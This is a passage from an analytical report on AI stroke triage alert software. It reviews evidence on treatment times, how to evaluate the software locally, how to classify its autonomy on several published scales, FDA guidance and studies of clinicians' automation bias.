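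Other changes in the registry were associated with larger reductions in waiting time. Transferred patients waited about 19 minutes less where only one doctor, rather than two, had to read the scan before they could be moved to the thrombectomy suite. They waited about 13 minutes less where the neurologist examined them in the suite rather than in the emergency department. These figures need some caution, because the same analysis linked regular meetings of the thrombectomy team to a wait 9 minutes longer. The meetings are unlikely to have caused the delay, so other differences between hospitals probably influenced the estimates.

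A follow-up to the Houston trial suggests that messaging may have helped speed up treatment. In *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2026) counted how many people used the app at each centre every week and how many comments they wrote per patient. Each additional comment per patient was associated with a door-to-groin time 2.6 minutes shorter (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1), while the number of users made no measurable difference. The messages may have sped up treatment, or well-organised teams may both write more and work faster. Data from 101 patients at four hospitals cannot show which explanation is right.

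In the Florida study, only about half of the time saved came after the CTA reading. Akhter and colleagues suggest that some of the rest came from the app's "code stroke" message. This message alerts every team at once that a possible stroke patient is on the way, and sending it does not require an algorithm that can read a scan.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Gothenburg, where times fell even though the region did not use the Brainomix chat or the function that marks patients as candidates for thrombectomy. But the on-call neurologist could now open any scan in the region on a phone, together with blood-flow maps that radiologists used to prepare by hand. The maps arrived only about a minute sooner, or three minutes sooner at the referring hospitals. Most of the gain came after the maps arrived, perhaps because specialists who could see the scans and maps themselves needed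 fewer phone calls to decide.

No study has yet measured the effect of the alert separately from that of the shared images and chat. Together, the results suggest that much of the benefit comes from showing the scan to the person who decides on treatment and letting the team talk in one place. The alert should help most when nobody else would have told that person to look.

### England's national evaluation

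The largest study comes from England, where the health service introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke at 26 hospitals. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, compared these hospitals with the other 81 that admit stroke patients. It used a national register of almost 453,000 stroke admissions from 2019 to 2023. The main measure was the share of stroke patients who had thrombectomy, which matters because many eligible patients in England never get it.

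The share rose from 2.3 to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals and from 1.6 to 2.6% at the others. If the share at the 26 had grown at the same relative rate as at the others, it would have reached 3.7 or 3.8%. The remaining increase of just under one percentage point is roughly 140 of the 751 thrombectomies they performed in the 14 months after the introduction, which is worthwhile but much less than the doubling suggests.

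Even this estimate could be too high or too low. The 26 hospitals were not chosen at random and may have been keener to improve than the comparison hospitals. But 69% of the comparison hospitals had also started using AI software by the end of the period, which could hide part of the benefit.

The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Clinicians had used the software for only 53.6% of ischemic stroke patients, and 5.9% of these had thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the others. Among transferred patients, the median door-in-door-out time was 128 minutes with the software and 192 without it.

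The comparison within hospitals may overstate the software's effect because clinicians decided when to use it. The patients they used it for had more severe strokes and less previous disability, both of which are reasons to consider thrombectomy. When the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, the odds ratio for having thrombectomy fell from 1.57 to 1.29, and differences that the register does not record could explain some of the remaining association. A larger share of patients in the software group left hospital able to look after themselves (47.1% against 45.6%), but 10.5% of each group died in hospital. Too few patients had a six-month follow-up to measure lasting disability. Four authors work for Brainomix, although the company's staff did not carry out the analysis.

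NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) described the results in stronger terms, reporting that patients were getting treatment more than an hour earlier and that around 15,000 had directly benefited. The hour matches the difference in door-in-door-out times between patients with and without the software, a comparison subject to the bias just described. The 15,000 matches the number of patients whose scans were reviewed with the software, more than nine in ten of whom did not have thrombectomy.

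### Northwell and the importance of the starting point

In December 2026, Maria Sanmartin of the Zucker School of Medicine at Hofstra/Northwell in New York presented a study of 876 ischemic stroke patients at a busy stroke centre. Mann (2026) reports in *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers* that 205 of the patients were treated from 2014 to 2018, before the hospital installed several AI tools, and 671 from 2021 to 2024, when it was using them. Sanmartin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the time from imaging to treatment or in where patients went after discharge.

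Sanmartin argues that the software had little to improve because the hospital had already invested heavily in a fast stroke service. This is plausible, but the two periods also differed in other ways. The later period contributed about four times as many patients per year, and doctors had begun to offer thrombectomy up to 24 hours after the first symptoms. A change in the kind of patient treated could hide a real gain as easily as it could create a false one.

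The other studies broadly fit her explanation. The table also includes two studies that Karlsson and colleagues describe, one by Hassan and colleagues and one by Figurelle and colleagues.

| Study | Interval measured | Before | Change with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | Door to groin, direct arrivals | 207 min | 86 min shorter |
| Figurelle and colleagues | Door to groin, direct arrivals | 127 min | 41 min shorter |
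| Akhter and colleagues | Door to groin, direct arrivals | 109 min | 34 min shorter |
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Door to groin, direct arrivals | 100 min | 11 min shorter |
| Karlsson and colleagues, referring hospitals | First CT to groin | 120 min | 21 min shorter |
| Karlsson and colleagues, main centre | First CT to groin | 36 min | no significant change |
| Olive-Gadea and colleagues | Arrival to transfer request | 59 min | no significant change |

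Slow hospitals gained more, but the software may not explain all of that gain. A hospital is more likely to buy software after an unusually bad year, and its times would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Slow hospitals also have more to gain from any other improvements they make at the same time. Before the software was introduced, times at the Florida and Houston centres differed by only nine minutes, yet the reported saving was three times as large in Florida. The smaller figure comes from the randomised trial and is the safer one to plan with.

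Comparisons within one study are more convincing because the hospitals share the same software and methods. In Gothenburg, the gain was at the referring hospitals. In England, the link between using the software and having thrombectomy was also stronger at hospitals that do not perform the procedure (odds ratio 2.34) than at those that do (1.28).

How much an alert can help depends on how soon the right specialist already sees the scan, not on the total time. In Catalonia, the hour from arrival to the transfer request left plenty of room for improvement, but the neurologist was already on the call and looking at the scan. An alert could help a great deal if the specialist takes 40 minutes to see a scan at night, but if it takes five, the delay lies elsewhere, and a second transport team or a change in who may approve thrombectomy is likely to achieve more.

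### Designing a local evaluation

Sanmartin advises hospitals to evaluate these tools after installing them, but a hospital has to start collecting data several months before the launch. It should record when each patient arrived, when the CTA ended, when a specialist first opened the images, when that specialist decided on treatment or transfer, and when the patient left or had the groin puncture. If the software is already running with its alerts off, as in Houston, the hospital can also use those months to test its accuracy.

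A network of hospitals can copy the stepped design, with the starting order drawn at random. It could also test whether the algorithm adds any benefit beyond the messaging, which the published studies leave open. Every hospital would first get the phone images and the group chat. A few months later, the alerts would start at one hospital after another, and any further improvement would then come from the algorithm. This costs little more than an ordinary rollout, provided the supplier agrees to switch the alerts on separately.

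A single hospital has to settle for a time series. It should plot the monthly median for at least a year before and after the launch and look for a sudden drop, not just a lower average. It also needs a dated list of everything else that changed, such as scan protocols, staffing, anaesthesia and ambulance arrangements. Without such a record, the Catalan researchers might have credited the software with a half-hour reduction that probably came from more CTAs at the referring hospitals.

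The evaluation should cover every patient scanned for a suspected stroke, so that it counts false alerts, missed LVOs and unnecessary transfers, and shows whether the hospital has started to treat different patients. If the software leads to thrombectomy for people whom doctors would previously have overlooked, and their cases are complicated, the average door-to-groin time could rise even though patients are better off. Staff should assign patients to the "before" or "after" group by scan date, whether or not anyone opened the app. Grouping them by actual use would repeat the weakness of the English comparison.

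Small hospitals will struggle to detect a change in door-to-groin time. The spread of times in Houston suggests a standard deviation of about 28 minutes. With that much variation, a hospital needs about 100 thrombectomy patients before the launch and 100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-minute improvement. A hospital that does 50 thrombectomies a year would take four years to collect that data. It would need more patients if it also had to allow for a trend.

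The time from the end of the CTA to the specialist's first look at the images is a better main measure for such a hospital. It is available for every patient with an LVO, including those who do not have thrombectomy, and it varies less because it leaves out transport and preparation. A hospital that does not shorten this interval has little reason to expect earlier groin punctures. If the interval shortens but the groin puncture comes no sooner, the records will show which later step is now holding patients up.

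## Classifying how autonomous the system is

When a hospital switches on stroke alerts, software chooses which patients a specialist hears about first, and nobody approves the choice beforehand. Medical informatics researchers therefore put such software in the most autonomous of three classes, whereas the FDA calls ContaCT "notification-only". The disagreement matters because a hospital that thinks of the software as a messaging service may not appoint anyone to supervise its choices.

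### Four stages and three levels

The informatics researchers studied devices that used machine learning, supported clinicians' tasks or decisions and had FDA authorisation by February 2020. They could not search the FDA's databases directly for machine learning, so they searched the internet for candidates and may have missed some. Of the 137 candidates they found, 49 met their criteria.

Researchers first worked out which part of the clinician's work each of the 49 devices took over. A clinician senses information, interprets it, decides what to do and acts. Parasuraman and colleagues had matched these steps to four stages of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces this line of research back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. The table shows the highest stage that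 each device reached.

| Stage | What the device does | Example | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Presents raw data, perhaps sorted or enhanced | SubtleMR, which reduces noise in MRI scans | 4 |
| Information analysis | Produces new information but not the answer | icobrain, which measures the volume of brain structures | 14 |
| Decision selection | Supplies an answer for the task | BriefCase, which flags scans with a suspected LVO, brain bleed or other urgent finding | 29 |
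| Action implementation | Carries out the decision | FluoroShield, which adjusts the X-ray beam during live imaging | 2 |

The boundary between analysing information and selecting a decision is easiest to see in devices that read heart tracings. Measuring how long one part of the heartbeat lasts counts as analysis, while reporting whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, counts as selecting a decision.

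A device can reach a decision and still need a clinician's approval, so the stage alone does not show how independently it works. The researchers therefore added a scale of device autonomy with three levels:

- Assistive device: the clinician and the device both work on the task, and the clinician has to confirm or approve the output.
- Autonomous information: the device contributes something separate, such as a measurement, which the clinician uses to make the decision.
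- Autonomous decision: the device itself provides the decision for the clinical task, and either a clinician or the device can then act on it.

The levels are based on the FDA's authorisation documents, so the results describe how manufacturers meant clinicians to use the devices, which may differ from how clinicians use them in practice.

### Applying the method to a stroke alert

The first step in classifying ContaCT's autonomy is to name its task, which is to pick out the CTAs that a neurovascular specialist should look at straight away. The radiologist still reads the CTA for the formal report, which is a separate task.

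ContaCT makes the decision by applying its 60 mm threshold, with no input from the specialist at this point.

Finally, nobody has to confirm ContaCT's decision before it takes effect. The software sends its message seconds after the analysis ends, and this may be the first the specialist hears of the patient. ContaCT therefore provides an autonomous decision. The same is true when it sends no message, because it has then decided, also without confirmation, that the scan needs no early look.

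How autonomous a device seems depends heavily on which task is considered. The researchers usually recognised assistive devices by statements in the FDA documents that left the decision to the clinician. One device in that group carried a warning against using it "in lieu of full patient evaluation" or relying on it alone for a diagnosis. ContaCT's indications for use, in the Innolitics transcript, contain almost the same warning, so someone who searched only for such statements would class it as assistive. The researchers' classification makes sense because the warning covers diagnosis and treatment and does not require anyone to approve an alert.

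Of the 49 devices, the researchers classed 23 as assistive, 12 as providing autonomous information and 14 as providing autonomous decisions. Most of the 14 were triage tools. The group also included IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes.

Two of the researchers rated every device independently. Their agreement on the level of autonomy was almost perfect, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 0.98), where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement on the stage of automation was lower, at 0.70 (0.53 to 0.82). Both raters belonged to the team that devised the autonomy scale, so members of a hospital committee using it for the first time might agree less often. High agreement also does not show that triage is the right task to classify.

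A follow-up, *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), covered 104 devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. It classed 52% as assistive, 27% as autonomous information and 21% as autonomous decision. The autonomous decision share had been 29% in the earlier study. The follow-up interprets the large share of assistive devices as a sign of caution about machine learning in clinical decisions. The mix of products could also explain it, because diagnostic devices made up 78% of the later group and 71% of the earlier one, and their manufacturers often require a clinician to confirm the result.

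### What the US definition restricts

21 CFR 892.2080 is the US rule that defines triage software. Its description of the device type, in the January 2025 text on FindLaw, matches the one in the FDA's 2018 decision on ContaCT. The software must not mark the image or remove a case from the queue, and standard care stays the default for every case.

These conditions protect the diagnosis, but none of them requires a person to approve a notification. Every case stays in the queue, so a radiologist still reads each scan. A scan without an alert should follow the same route as it would without the software, because standard care is the default.

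The ban on marking also distinguishes triage software from software that directs a clinician's attention to suspicious parts of an image, such as a mammogram. An FDA order in January 2020 covered this second type (Federal Register, 2020). A commenter asked whether the order also covered software that suggests the order of cases in a worklist. The FDA replied that such a product was probably a triage device and fell under the separate rule.

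On the device-autonomy scale, software that cannot mark the image is more autonomous than software that can. The informatics researchers classed every device that marked features in an image as assistive, because the clinician looks at the mark and accepts or rejects it. An alert without a mark gives the specialist less to check. The ban on marking therefore limits how much the software can influence the reading of the image, but not its ability to send alerts.

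The FDA allows that the software carries out triage. Its *Product Classification* describes a device that "identifies or prioritizes time sensitive imaging for review" and provides no other information from its analysis. This is compatible with the informatics researchers' account, because the phrase "notification-only" separates the choice of scan from diagnosis. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, use similar language to the FDA. They write that software may "prioritize cases" before a clinician's review, and reserve "autonomously" for software that interprets images without review.

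Other devices also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting how people oversee an AI system, with several completed examples. It describes software that scores recorded job interviews as fully automating the evaluation of applicants, although a hiring manager decides whom to invite and can ignore the score. Another example is an insulin pump that adjusts the background dose by itself, even during sleep, but relies on the wearer to start the doses for meals. A single level of autonomy for the pump would be wrong for one of these tasks. The same applies to stroke triage software, which has high autonomy in choosing scans and almost none in diagnosing patients.

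### Is a message a decision or an action?

The informatics researchers placed triage notifications at the decision stage, the stage before action. Both devices they placed at the action stage control equipment. FluoroShield adjusts an X-ray beam, and Caption Guidance automatically captures an ultrasound image when the quality is good enough. By comparison, a message seems to be only a way of reporting a decision, and the action begins when the specialist opens the scan.

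A good argument against this view is that a phone alert carries out the triage decision. The decision is that somebody should look at a scan now, and the alert gets that person's attention. An alert at three in the morning wakes the specialist before they can judge whether it was justified, and nobody can undo the interruption.

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment, divides autonomy more finely into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. For ContaCT, the options are to send an alert or not, and Viz.ai's engineers fixed them in advance. The software selects one by applying the threshold and executes it by sending the message. Monitoring depends on the installation. Some hospitals may track whether anyone has acknowledged an alert and pass it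 to a second person if nobody has, while others may not monitor it.

Software that flags a scan in the worklist selects which scan to prioritize, but the radiologist has to carry out that choice by opening it early. Software that automatically reorders the worklist also carries out the choice by moving the scan, although the radiologist can still open a different one first.

Sending a message is therefore best treated as a limited action, because it completes the notification but does not start any treatment. A hospital that wanted a check could add one between selecting the action and executing it. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance does this by letting a radiologist decide whether to issue a critical alert, so the alert would come from an assistive device.

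### The same alert on other scales

Several groups have adapted the automation levels used for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* describes five degrees of automation in medicine: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, says the level should depend mainly on who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how specific the setting is.

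For a stroke alert, the software does the monitoring, the specialist responds, and the radiologist who reads every scan is the backup. The setting is limited to one disease and one type of scan. These factors suggest a low or middle level of autonomy even though no one approves the alert, because the scheme, unlike the device-autonomy scale, takes the backup into account.

*When Doctors and AI Interact* also criticises the idea of autonomy behind such schemes, because an algorithm depends heavily on the many people who helped to define its instructions. This is true of ContaCT. Engineers chose the threshold, hospital staff wrote the forwarding rules, and someone keeps the on-call list up to date. The objection is a useful reminder that people remain responsible for these choices, but it doesn't make the term meaningless. Autonomy can simply mean that no person takes part between the end of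 the scan and the arrival of the message.

*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) uses six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. It places automated prioritisation at level 2, partial automation, where the diagnosis is not final until a radiologist approves it. At level 3, software can diagnose without supervision under set conditions if a radiologist is available to override it. The levels describe the automation of radiology as a whole, so prioritisation counts as an early step towards automatic diagnosis. Level 2 also requires a radiologist's supervision, which fits the reading of the scan but not the alert, because the alert can reach the specialist before any radiologist knows of it.

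The American Medical Association's categories serve a different purpose. They help to define the codes that US insurers use to track and pay for medical services, and they took effect in January 2022. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, set out three:

- Assistive software detects clinically relevant data, and the physician does the analysis and interpretation.
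- Augmentative software analyses or quantifies data in a clinically meaningful way, and the physician interprets the result.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion by itself.

ContaCT fits best in the assistive category. It measures the arteries internally but reports only a suspected LVO to the specialist, and it does not reduce the physician's work. A product that also supplied blood-flow measurements might count as augmentative for that function. The device-autonomy scale defines "assistive" differently, requiring a clinician to confirm the output. A supplier could therefore truthfully call an alert assistive in a billing document while the informatics researchers class the same alert as an autonomous decision.

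Frank and colleagues divide the autonomous category into three levels. At level I, the software offers options that a physician has to put into effect. At level II, it starts the process but gives an alert or a chance to override it. At level III, it starts the process without needing a physician to act, and anyone who disagrees has to step in. These levels apply to diagnosis and management. If someone applied them to triage alone, a flag would resemble level I and a phone alert would resemble level III.

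More recent scales cover AI agents, which are systems that can take actions in their surroundings. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
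3. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
5. An observer can watch the agent's activity and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

Clinicians are observers for each stroke alert. The hospital can check the log afterwards or disconnect the software, but nobody can influence the result while the software analyses a scan. This classification puts software that applies a fixed threshold at the same level of autonomy as an agent that plans and writes a research report alone.

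Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent can use. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs constantly in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. The same is true of stroke triage software, which can do very little but acts without a person's approval.

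*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes a three-level scale for medical agents. At the middle level, cooperative autonomy, the agent takes the initiative but a clinician reviews its output before any clinical action. Stroke alert software partly fits this description, since it starts by itself and the specialist checks the images before treating anyone. Unlike agents at this level, however, it does not break a task into steps or choose among tools.

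The table shows where a phone alert falls on five of the scales, depending on the task. The informatics researchers made the triage placement in the first row, and Ghuwalewala and colleagues put prioritisation at level 2. The other entries come from applying the published definitions to the alert.

| Scale | If the task is diagnosis | If the task is triage |
|---|---|---|
| Device-autonomy scale, three levels | Assistive at most | Autonomous decision, the highest level |
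| Scheme in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, five levels | Clinical decision support, level 2 | Conditional automation, level 3 |
| Ghuwalewala and colleagues, levels 0 to 5 | Partial automation, level 2 | Partial automation, level 2 |
| American Medical Association, three categories | Assistive, the lowest | Autonomous |
| Feng and colleagues, five levels | User as operator, level 1 | User as observer, level 5 |

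Four of the five scales give a higher level in the last column. The exception is Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale, which puts prioritisation and supervised diagnosis at the same level. Anyone who quotes a level of autonomy for stroke triage software should therefore first say which task it applies to.

### For and against the label "high autonomy"

Supporters of calling the software highly autonomous can point out that it acts on every suitable scan at any hour, and that no one can stop an unjustified alert or notice at once that one is missing. With ContaCT, the hospital cannot change the threshold, and the specialist receives no probability or explanation to help judge the result. The software's choices also affect treatment. In Houston, thrombectomy began about 11 minutes sooner after the hospitals switched on the alerts and messaging. If a nurse sorted stroke scans with this much freedom,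 the hospital would expect someone to review the nurse's choices from time to time. Calling the software highly autonomous makes it more likely that someone will review its choices too.

Opponents can reply that "autonomous" is misleading for a program that compares one measurement with a fixed number. Clinicians still make the diagnosis and choose the treatment, and a radiologist reads every scan. The software also has not taken a decision away from anyone, because nobody sorted unread CTAs by their content before it arrived. The informatics researchers themselves noted that triage devices seem to supplement clinicians' work rather than replace any of it.

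A high rating could also lead to badly chosen safeguards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. If a hospital chose controls by level alone, it would apply the strictest to the stroke alert and lighter ones to an agent that drafts treatment plans for a doctor's approval. But a doctor who approves dozens of plans a day could easily let a dangerous one through.

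On balance, the label "autonomous" accurately describes how the system selects scans but is misleading for the system as a whole. "Autonomous triage with human diagnosis" is longer but harder to misunderstand. The argument that the software only supplements existing work depends on staff working as they did before, and automation bias can change how they work.

### Severity and reversibility

ContaCT and IDx-DR share the top level of the device-autonomy scale, but the level does not reflect how quickly an error causes harm or how likely someone is to catch it. If ContaCT misses an LVO, a radiologist will still read the scan, usually within the hour. IDx-DR works in primary care, where a specialist might never see the patient without a referral. If it misses damage to the retina, the patient may have to wait for a later examination. But an hour's delay matters far more in a stroke than in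 slowly progressing eye disease.

The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America raised a similar point when the FDA held a workshop on AI in imaging in February 2020. According to Wellnhofer, they disputed whether IDx-DR was a good model for autonomous software in radiology. They argued that its output leads only to a referral, whereas errors in radiology could put patients at much greater risk.

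The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has a grid that classifies this kind of risk by how serious the patient's condition is and how clinicians use the software's output. Category IV is the highest risk.

| Use of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform management | I | I | II |
| To drive management | I | II | III |
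| To treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

An acute stroke is a critical condition, and an alert that prompts a specialist to open the scan probably drives clinical management, which puts it in category III. If the alert only informed clinicians, it would be in category II. These categories are different from the FDA's device classes, which also use Roman numerals.

The autonomy scales leave out what the grid covers, but the grid would put software that had to wait for a radiologist's approval before each alert in the same category as software that sends alerts by itself. A hospital therefore needs both kinds of classification, and even together they don't cover whether staff can reverse an error. A specialist can dismiss a false alert after a few minutes. If a false alert moves another patient's scan down the list, a radiologist can move it back up but can't undo the delay.

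Neither classification covers how far an error can spread. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a report from a 2026 conference of the Royal College of Radiologists, describes work by Hatim Abdulhussein's team at Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, part of an innovation network in the English health service. Alongside a five-level autonomy scale, the team has drawn up twelve dimensions of risk, including an agent's reach, persistence and access to data. For stroke alerts, reach is probably the most important of these three. A faulty update at one hospital might affect a few patients before staff noticed, but on a server shared across a network it could affect every site at once.

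*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy in four parts because a single label can hide important differences. The parts are what the machine can physically do, what the AI can recommend or prioritise, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The last three apply to stroke triage software with little change.

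### Four configurations of the same software

A hospital can often choose how much autonomy to give a product. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, distinguishes what an agent can do from the autonomy an organisation allows it. An assessment of capability should inform the permitted level but not determine it. In triage, the same algorithm can be used to flag a scan, send a phone alert or reorder the worklist.

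Flagging gives the software the least freedom. For example, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a chest X-ray product, flags suspected cases but does not proactively alert specialists, reorder the queue or remove anything from it, according to its FDA summary on Innolitics. The informatics researchers classed both flags and phone alerts as autonomous decisions. That is right if the task is to identify urgent scans, but if the task is to set the reading order, the radiologist makes the decision and the flag is assistive.

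The opposite extreme would be a system that removes scans from the queue when it finds no LVO. Such a system is hypothetical for stroke triage and would fall outside the US definition. With ContaCT's 2018 accuracy and an LVO in one scan out of ten, the software would leave 818 of every 1,000 scans unflagged. Removing them would cut the radiologist's reading by more than four-fifths, so the idea might appeal to a department short of staff. But 12 of those 818 scans would show an LVO, and nobody would find it unless a neurologist happened to open the images. Bleeds, tumours and other findings the software does not look for would also go unread.

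The algorithm would miss the same 12 LVOs if it sent phone alerts, but a radiologist would still have a chance to find them. By removing scans, the software would in effect also diagnose patients as having nothing that needs a radiologist's attention.

Similar systems exist for other scans. Wellnhofer describes ChestLink, the first product certified in Europe to automate part of the chest X-ray workflow without a radiologist. Each installation starts with an audit of the hospital's old X-rays to find what share the software can handle. Radiologists and the company's medical staff then check its reports before it can report alone. Before certification, it processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at several pilot sites. A hospital that wanted to remove stroke scans from the queue would need at least this much preparation, and a mistake would harm the patient much sooner.

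| Configuration | Who decides which scan comes first | Who makes the diagnosis | Within the US definition? | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The radiologist, after seeing the software's suggestion | Clinicians | Yes | The radiologist may open the wrong scan first, but can switch to another at once |
| Phone alert | The software, for the specialist's attention; the radiologist's list is unchanged | Clinicians | Yes | A false alert takes a few minutes of the specialist's time; a missed LVO waits for the ordinary reading |
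| Automatic reordering | The software, unless the radiologist chooses another scan | Clinicians | Probably, since every scan stays in the queue | Other patients wait longer, including those whose LVO the software missed |
| Removal from the queue (hypothetical) | The software | The software, for every scan it removes | No | Nobody may notice a missed LVO until the patient gets worse |

The phone alert, automatic reordering and removal all reach the top level of the device-autonomy scale for the choice of scan, so a hospital's records should describe the configuration as well as the level. For a phone alert, the entry could read: "The software alerts the on-call specialist without prior approval. It makes no diagnosis, and a radiologist reads every scan." The hospital should review the entry whenever someone changes the settings. An administrator may need only a few minutes to switch from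 a flag to automatic reordering, but some patients will then wait longer because of a choice that no clinician made.

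## Keeping clinicians in charge of the reading

The software sends stroke alerts without a clinician's approval, so clinicians can take control only beforehand, through the hospital's rules for handling alerts, or afterwards, when they open the scan. The FDA accepted that ContaCT would miss some LVOs, because radiologists would still read every scan as usual. That safeguard weakens if staff treat an alert as a diagnosis, or read a scan less carefully because no alert came.

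### The FDA's 2022 letter

The FDA wrote to health care providers on 11 April 2022, four years after it authorised ContaCT, because information from everyday use suggested that some of them might not know what LVO triage software was for. It warned that using the software for diagnosis, or for arteries it was not designed to check, could delay or prevent a diagnosis, and that patients could be injured or die as a result. The agency gave no figures and described no individual cases. It made five recommendations:

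- Never use the software as a replacement for an imaging physician's interpretation.
- Recognise that it cannot rule out an LVO, and that a scan without a flag may still contain one.
- Recognise that it can improve workflow when staff use it to prioritise scans and not to diagnose.
- Recognise that it removes no scan from the queue, and that physicians still interpret the unflagged ones.
- Know which arteries the manufacturer designed and tested the product for, and check the labelling or ask the manufacturer if in doubt.

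In July 2023 the FDA added the study by Kunst and colleagues to the letter and left the recommendations unchanged. The study illustrates the second recommendation well. Across all the arteries the researchers examined, about four in ten blockages produced no alert at either hospital.

The recommendations mostly cover what clinicians should know. A tired radiologist who knows the software can miss an LVO may still not look more closely at an unflagged scan, so hospitals also need procedures.

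### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found that people both act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. In stroke care, a specialist might request a transfer after a false alert for a patient whose artery is only narrowed, or a radiologist might skim a CTA because no alert arrived. Knowable Magazine calls the second error automation complacency.

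The second error may be the more dangerous one for experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's NHS breast screening programme assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial product that marked suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these scans with the software, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without it.

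The same readers coped well with false prompts. On the 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The study was small, and every reader used the software in the second round, so something other than the software could have changed between rounds. It also tested only one supplier's product, on readers with little experience of working with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

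False findings mislead less experienced readers more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 MR scans. The software marked at least one false finding on half of the scans. Radiology residents rated 19 of 30 such spots as certainly normal without the software, but only seven with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, compared with nine times without it. The most experienced neuroradiologists rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal either way.

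The software also helped the residents detect real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, so they would have missed more without it.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

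A more reassuring result comes from pathology, where *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in only about 7% of the consultations counted. Pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the software was right. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors worse.

None of these experiments tested LVO alerts, and all of them took place outside routine care. In the mammography study, 28 of the 60 software results were wrong, a far higher share than a stroke team would see. Readers who see that many errors may become wary. Where the software is usually right, clinicians may come to trust the absence of an alert more, a risk that *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls "AI omission trust". The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists, including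 among experts, but they are not a basis for predicting how many LVOs it would cause a hospital to miss.

### When the specialist sees the scan first

The radiologist usually reads the CTA and then phones the specialist. A phone alert can reverse this order. The specialist sees a compressed preview with a message flagging a suspected LVO, and may have started planning treatment by the time the radiologist opens the scan. The radiologist then reads it knowing that colleagues already expect a blockage.

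The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) pointed to two risks in this arrangement. Clinicians may act on the software's result before the radiologist has a chance to check it, and they may mistake a triage result for a diagnosis because the app carries little or no warning that it is for triage only. Both risks are greater where no radiologist is available to read the scan at once, which is also where a fast alert is most useful.

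The phone screen is another limitation. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal explained that small arteries pass in and out of successive slices, so the reader has to scroll to trace each one. That is hard on a smartphone in a bright room. He added that specialists who study their own images closely in the operating suite may not examine the CT as closely. A trained reader can often see a blocked M1 even on a phone, but blockages further along are easier to miss, and the software is also worse at detecting them.

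ContaCT's conditions of use, as Innolitics transcribed them, require specialists to open the full images before any "care-related decisions or requests". On a strict reading, that includes a request for a transfer. A specialist at home may lose several minutes finding a computer, so the hospital should supply a laptop with a diagnostic viewer or have the radiologist open the images while talking with the specialist. The alert should also have a plain label, such as "Suspected LVO, not yet read by a radiologist".

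### Who receives an alert and how fast they respond

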